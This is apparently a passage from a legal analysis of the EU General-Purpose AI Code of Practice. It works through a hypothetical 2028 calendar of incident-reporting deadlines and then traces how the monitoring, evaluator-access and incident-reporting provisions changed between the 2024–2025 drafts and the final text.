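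| Last day in 2028 | Who reports | To whom | Rule | Clock started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 March | Ambulance service | The software company, then the Portuguese market surveillance authority | Article 26(5), with the draft's 24 hours | 2 March |
| Tuesday 7 March | Ambulance service | The national cyber incident response team | NIS2 early warning | 6 March |
| Thursday 9 March | Ambulance service | The same team | NIS2 notification | 6 March |
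| Thursday 9 March | Ambulance service | The data protection authority | GDPR | 6 March |
| Saturday 11 March | Model's provider | The AI Office | Code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 March |
| Sunday 12 March | Software company | The Portuguese market surveillance authority | Article 73, ten days for a death | 2 March |
| Thursday 16 March | Model's provider | The AI Office | Code, ten days for a death | 6 March |
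| Saturday 8 April | Model's provider | The AI Office | Code, first update, if it first reported on 11 March | 11 March |
| Sunday 9 April | Ambulance service | The national cyber incident response team | NIS2 final report, if it sent the notification on 9 March | 9 March |

The software company probably has until Monday 13 March, because the EU rule on weekend deadlines applies to legislation, though it may not cover the Code. The model's provider already knows about the death, so it would be sensible to include it in the report due on 11 March.

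The NIS2 dates are open to dispute. The ambulance service learned of the attack on 6 March, but an authority could argue that the failure was already a significant incident on 2 March, when the service knew that someone had died. The service can avoid this dispute by sending an early warning on 3 March and listing the cause as unknown. The start of the GDPR deadline period is clearer, because a wrong ranking did not by itself show that any data had leaked. If the leak is likely to put the 900 callers at high risk, the service must inform them as well.

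The market surveillance authority, the data protection authority, the response team, the AI Office and the police could all investigate the same night's events. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems has a field for other incident reporting duties, where the software company can list the parallel reports. The nine items in the Code's reports include no similar field, so the model's provider would have to mention the parallel reports in its account of events or in a cover note.

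The model's provider appears in this calendar only because the software company chose to call it on 6 March. If the company had not called, it could still have met all its duties to the market surveillance authority, and the AI Office might have first learned of the death from Portugal.

If the signatory had developed the dispatch software itself, the report under Article 73 would go to the AI Office instead of the Portuguese authority. The signatory would also have known on 2 March that its own model was involved, so both ten-day limits for the death would run from that day.

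If the product were the hospital app from the earlier examples and counted as a medical device, the app maker would instead report the death under the medical device rules. It would have to report under Article 73 only if the incident also infringed fundamental rights. The model's provider would still have to report the death to the AI Office under Article 55.

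## How the provisions changed from draft to draft

Independent experts wrote three drafts of the Code, which the Commission published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of July 2025. Where the final text is vague, the drafts may show what the experts meant, or what they tried and abandoned. For monitoring, the experts dropped numerical targets and let signatories choose their methods. They made the serious incident provisions more precise, setting four reporting deadlines in days in the March draft after setting none in the December draft.

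### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs and gave them legal advice. They divided the work among four groups, one for transparency and copyright and three for systemic risk. The drafts placed monitoring after release under risk assessment and incident reporting under governance, and different groups handled those two subjects.

A public consultation in 2024 drew 427 submissions. Providers also gave their views at a workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After the first draft appeared on 14 November, each working group held a meeting with stakeholders, and participants had two weeks to comment in writing, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The experts received 354 submissions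 on that draft and 336 on the second, which the Commission published on 19 December. Comments on the March draft closed on 30 March. The experts also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The final text came more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

The best evidence of why provisions changed is in the notes that the drafters added to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). These notes summarise the comments the drafters had received and explain many of their changes. They usually attribute comments to "stakeholders" or "providers" without naming anyone, so they show how the drafters understood the criticism, which may differ from what the critics wrote. The final text has no such notes, so explanations for changes between March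 and July are mostly inference.

### The drafts side by side

The November draft left many details unspecified. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it provided for monitoring after deployment. It also provided for outside assessment before and after release. It mentioned near misses in one passage on incidents but not in another, and respondents asked what a serious incident was and how to identify and report one. The December draft was the first to answer these questions in detail, so the table starts there.

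| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring methods | Measure 10.12: monitoring compulsory only for risks at the highest tier; signatories "encouraged to consider" a list of methods | Measure II.4.14: signatories "shall consider" suitable methods, with ten examples; two further kinds of information compulsory | Measure 3.5: signatories take eleven examples into account, including the two kinds of information that were compulsory in March |
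| Outside evaluators' access after release | Measure 16.2: "secure and non-restrictive access"; target of 30 days from request to access | Measure II.11.2: research programme with API access and free credits, including versions without certain safeguards | Measure 3.5: "adequate free access", now including chains of thought; similarly safe or safer models exempt |
| Protection of researchers | Measure 16.2: "safe harbour"; target of allowing publication after 60 days | Measure II.11.2: no legal or technical retaliation, on four conditions; publication after at most 30 days, with one exception | Measure 3.5: the same promise, on five conditions; 30 business days, with a broader exception |
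| Incident categories and limits | Commitment 17: the Act's four harms; no limits in days | Measure II.12.3: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for grave physical harm, 15 for other harms | Measure 9.3: the same numbers, but the 10-day limit applies to deaths |
| Follow-up reports and retention | Commitment 17: updates "where appropriate"; records kept for 12 months | Measures II.12.3 and II.12.4: updates at least every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution; 36 months | Measures 9.3 and 9.4: the same schedule; five years |

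The drafters reorganised the Code with each draft, so the provision numbers changed and the same number can refer to different subjects. For example, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the November draft's Sub-Measure 17.1, which covers outside testing, but the notes in the December draft use "Measure 17.1" for a November passage on near misses.

### Numerical targets for monitoring

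The December draft contained performance indicators, which set targets for many of its measures. For monitoring after release, a signatory would have aimed to:

- use at least three forms of monitoring for 75 per cent of its risks at the highest tiers;
- use at least one form for 50 per cent of its risks at lower tiers;
- obtain usable evidence about the highest-tier risks from 50 per cent of its licensees.

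The drafters removed all indicators in March and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final text. In their note on monitoring, they described the targets as "inflexible and vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without serving its purpose. For example, a signatory with four risks at the highest tier could have met the first target by covering three and leaving out the one hardest to monitor. A feedback button, a web form and a public leaderboard might have counted as three forms of monitoring even for a risk that none of them could detect.

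In their note on how companies assign responsibility for risk, the drafters also reported that some stakeholders had mistaken the indicators there for compulsory rules. These are good reasons for removing the targets, but nothing comparable replaced them, so an assessor has no minimum number of sources to check against.

### From required information to suggested methods

In December the drafters wrote that they let signatories choose their monitoring methods because they did not want to prescribe a single technique that might not suit a company's business. In March they added that there was "no general requirement to use specific techniques, such as logging or licensing". Signatories could choose according to their capabilities, business model and the risk, within the limits of EU privacy law.

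The drafters weakened the provisions on information from customers the most. Under the December draft, signatories would have had to require customers, in their licences, to share key evidence about systemic risks, and to enforce those terms, especially where other methods did not produce enough information. By March, signatories only had to use "best efforts" to cooperate with customers, because the drafters wanted to give them flexible options. The final Measure 3.5 does not mention such cooperation, which remains only in a recital.

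The reason for this last step is unknown. The drafters may have thought the recital was enough, or providers may have convinced them that providers could not make customers cooperate. Even the December wording would not have solved the problem in the hospital example, since a single missed allergy is hardly key evidence about a systemic risk. That wording would have been more useful if a customer had found that its agents repeatedly broke into other companies' networks.

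Two other duties became optional between March and July. The March draft required signatories to collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and about aspects of closed models that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. The final text lists both as examples from which signatories can choose. The drafters may have intended this as a concession, or they may have merged two lists and changed the legal effect unintentionally.

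The final list also omits a suggestion from the December and March drafts, which encouraged signatories to invest in new ways of monitoring individual AI agents while protecting privacy, for instance through digital signatures. The final text mentions incident monitoring tools for agents only in Measure 5.1, as an example of a safety mitigation. The omission looks like a poor choice after the agent incidents of 2026. But the list contains only examples, and a signatory whose agents act on the open internet could hardly call its monitoring appropriate if it did not cover those agents.

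Some changes made the monitoring requirements stricter. The December draft required monitoring only for risks at the highest tier, while the final text requires it for every systemic risk the signatory has identified. The March draft required signatories to monitor the model in their own products only "as necessary" to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the final text omits those words.

### Disagreement over outside evaluators

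Outside testing before release was more controversial than access afterwards. The November draft named the AI Office as a possible tester, and The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external audits. According to the notes in the second draft, providers argued that there were not yet enough established evaluators, and that compulsory testing could become a system of official approval and might be unnecessary and onerous. Other stakeholders wanted stricter rules and stressed the importance of mandatory testing before deployment.

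The drafters looked for a compromise on outside assessment. In December they specified when it was necessary and let providers reject the assessors' recommendations. In March they gave signatories until November 2025 to start using outside assessors, confirmed that signatories did not have to choose the AI Office, and allowed them to turn down assessors who would not protect trade secrets. This account fits the published positions of industry bodies, which called the March rules burdensome, and of Partnership on AI, which defended external evaluation.

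Few respondents objected to the November provision on assessment after release. The December draft then included a promise of "non-restrictive access", which stakeholders criticised. In March, the drafters said that API access was enough and that signatories could set stricter criteria for more sensitive versions. In response to complaints about paperwork, they also let signatories consolidate the results of post-release assessments in an updated Model Report.

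The changes after the March draft strengthened some provisions for evaluators and weakened others. Evaluators gained access to chains of thought, and the Code no longer reserves free access for non-commercial research. But similarly safe or safer models became exempt, and signatories may now store and analyse evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk. The March draft had prohibited storing and analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The drafters did not publish a reason for this change, but companies probably want to see what evaluators do with a version that has few safeguards, which would explain it.

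The drafters dropped the December target of giving evaluators access within 30 days of a request, along with the other indicators. But they made the publication target part of the measure itself and shortened it from 60 days to 30. In July they changed "days" to "business days", which extends the period to about six weeks.

The March draft let a signatory delay publication beyond the set period only if disclosure would significantly increase systemic risk. The July text makes this an example of when a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", so a signatory can now argue for other reasons. Evaluators also gained broader protection. The March draft withdrew protection from those who intentionally accessed sensitive user data without the user's explicit consent, whereas the final text does so only if the access violates EU law.

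### How incident reporting became stricter

Commenters agreed more about incident reporting. According to the notes in the third draft, they broadly agreed that it was important and that the deadlines needed to be clearer, and they thought a tiered system might be appropriate. Some also asked how much evidence should trigger a report. The drafters responded by adapting Article 73, the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, which is why three of the Code's four deadlines match that article. The notes do not explain the five-day deadline for cybersecurity incidents.

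The drafters made several smaller changes between March and July:

- **Death and grave harm:** The ten-day limit applied in March to "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", and it now applies to deaths. A signatory whose model helped to put someone in a coma would probably have had ten days under the March draft and has fifteen under the final text.
- **Suspected links:** The March draft mentioned suspected or likely links only for the ten-day and fifteen-day limits. The final text uses the same standard of reasonable likelihood for all four.
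- **Cybersecurity:** The five days used to start when the signatory learned of the incident. They now start when it learns that its model was involved, which may be much later.
- **Similar incidents:** In March, signatories could freely choose between one report and several. They may now group incidents only if these occur within the reporting timelines, and must still meet the deadlines for the first one.

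Signatories must also look for incidents more actively. Measure 9.1 now requires them to review police and media reports and to help others report incidents, which the March draft gave only as examples of suitable methods.

The December draft encouraged signatories to report near misses as well as serious incidents, which resolved an inconsistency the drafters had noticed in the November text. By March, the reporting rules mentioned near misses only as information to include in the report on a later, similar incident. The final text keeps roughly that approach and also uses near misses in risk assessment. There is no published explanation of why the drafters stopped encouraging separate reports.

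The December draft would have let a signatory that had already reported an incident under another framework, such as the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, send that report to the AI Office instead of writing a new one. The final text omits this option, so a signatory should assume that it has to provide all the items in Measure 9.2, even if it copies some of them from its NIS2 report.

The drafters extended the retention period from 12 months to 36 because several stakeholders had found a year too short. They did not explain the later increase to five years. The longer period helps investigators when harm is discovered late, but companies may also hold sensitive information about victims for longer.

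### Two questions the drafts can answer

The drafts are most useful where the experts considered a specific rule, rejected it and explained why, as they did with monitoring retired models. Under the final Code's definition, post-market monitoring ends when a model is retired, but an assessor might argue that the Code's purpose requires the provider to keep monitoring downloaded copies.

The December draft required monitoring after a model's retirement. The drafters removed the requirement in March because it "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models" and was not the best use of resources. Because they considered downloadable models and decided against the duty, it is difficult to argue that the Code still implies it. The drafters did not explain in their note when such a model counts as retired, so it is unclear from the note whether deleting the provider's own copy is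 enough.

The drafts also help clarify whether a signatory may concentrate on the incidents that are easiest to find. Commitment 9 requires "appropriate" processes for tracking serious incidents. A signatory might think it appropriate to search for deaths, physical damage and failed infrastructure, and to ignore infringements of fundamental rights, which are harder to recognise.

The December draft told signatories to focus on incidents that were "more feasible to identify" and listed three of the Act's four harms, leaving out fundamental rights. Under that draft, a signatory could have come close to ignoring fundamental rights when tracking incidents. Some stakeholders objected, and the March draft dropped the passage and set a fifteen-day reporting deadline for infringements of fundamental rights. The final Commitment 9 links resources to severity, so a signatory can still devote more resources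 to more severe incidents, but it would struggle to defend a tracking process that ignored fundamental rights altogether.

### Why the drafts carry limited weight

Courts sometimes consult the drafts of a law to find out what the legislature intended. The Code's drafts are weaker evidence of intent, because no legislature adopted the Code and the signatories agreed only to the final text. Some signatories may never have read the drafts. The Commission and the member states also assessed only the final text when they confirmed the Code as adequate.

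Under recital (i) of the final text, readers should interpret the Code mainly in light of its purpose and follow any AI Office guidance on the Act. The recital does not mention the drafts. If AI Office guidance contradicted a drafter's note from March 2025, the guidance would take precedence.

In December the drafters warned that provisions they had left unchanged were not necessarily permanent, because they might not have got to them yet. They attributed missing elements to a lack of time. A provision they removed could also return. In March they dropped a fixed six-monthly cycle of re-evaluation to avoid unnecessary work, but in July they introduced the six-monthly updates of the Model Report.

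A deletion is weak evidence of a change in meaning unless the drafters gave a reason for it. The March draft required incident reports "immediately, and not later than" the limit, while the final text keeps only the limit. The drafters could not change Article 55's rule against undue delay, and they may have removed "immediately" because they thought it added nothing to the Act. The deletion therefore gives little support to the argument that a signatory may now always wait until the last day.

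The promise not to retaliate against evaluators raises a similar problem. An indicator in the December draft protected them from "legal or financial consequences", while the final text prohibits "legal or technical" retaliation. The drafters removed all the indicators together, so the loss of the word "financial" is weak evidence that they wanted to allow financial pressure, though a company that cancelled a critic's research grant could argue that they had removed that protection deliberately.

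The drafts provide somewhat better evidence on whether signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach that causes none of the Act's four harms. The March draft listed "a serious cybersecurity incident involving" the model as a separate category and counted the reporting deadline from when the signatory learned of it, which suggests that the drafters saw such an incident as reportable in itself. However, that draft gave priority to the Act's definition of a serious incident, so it already contained the conflict between that definition and the five-day limit.
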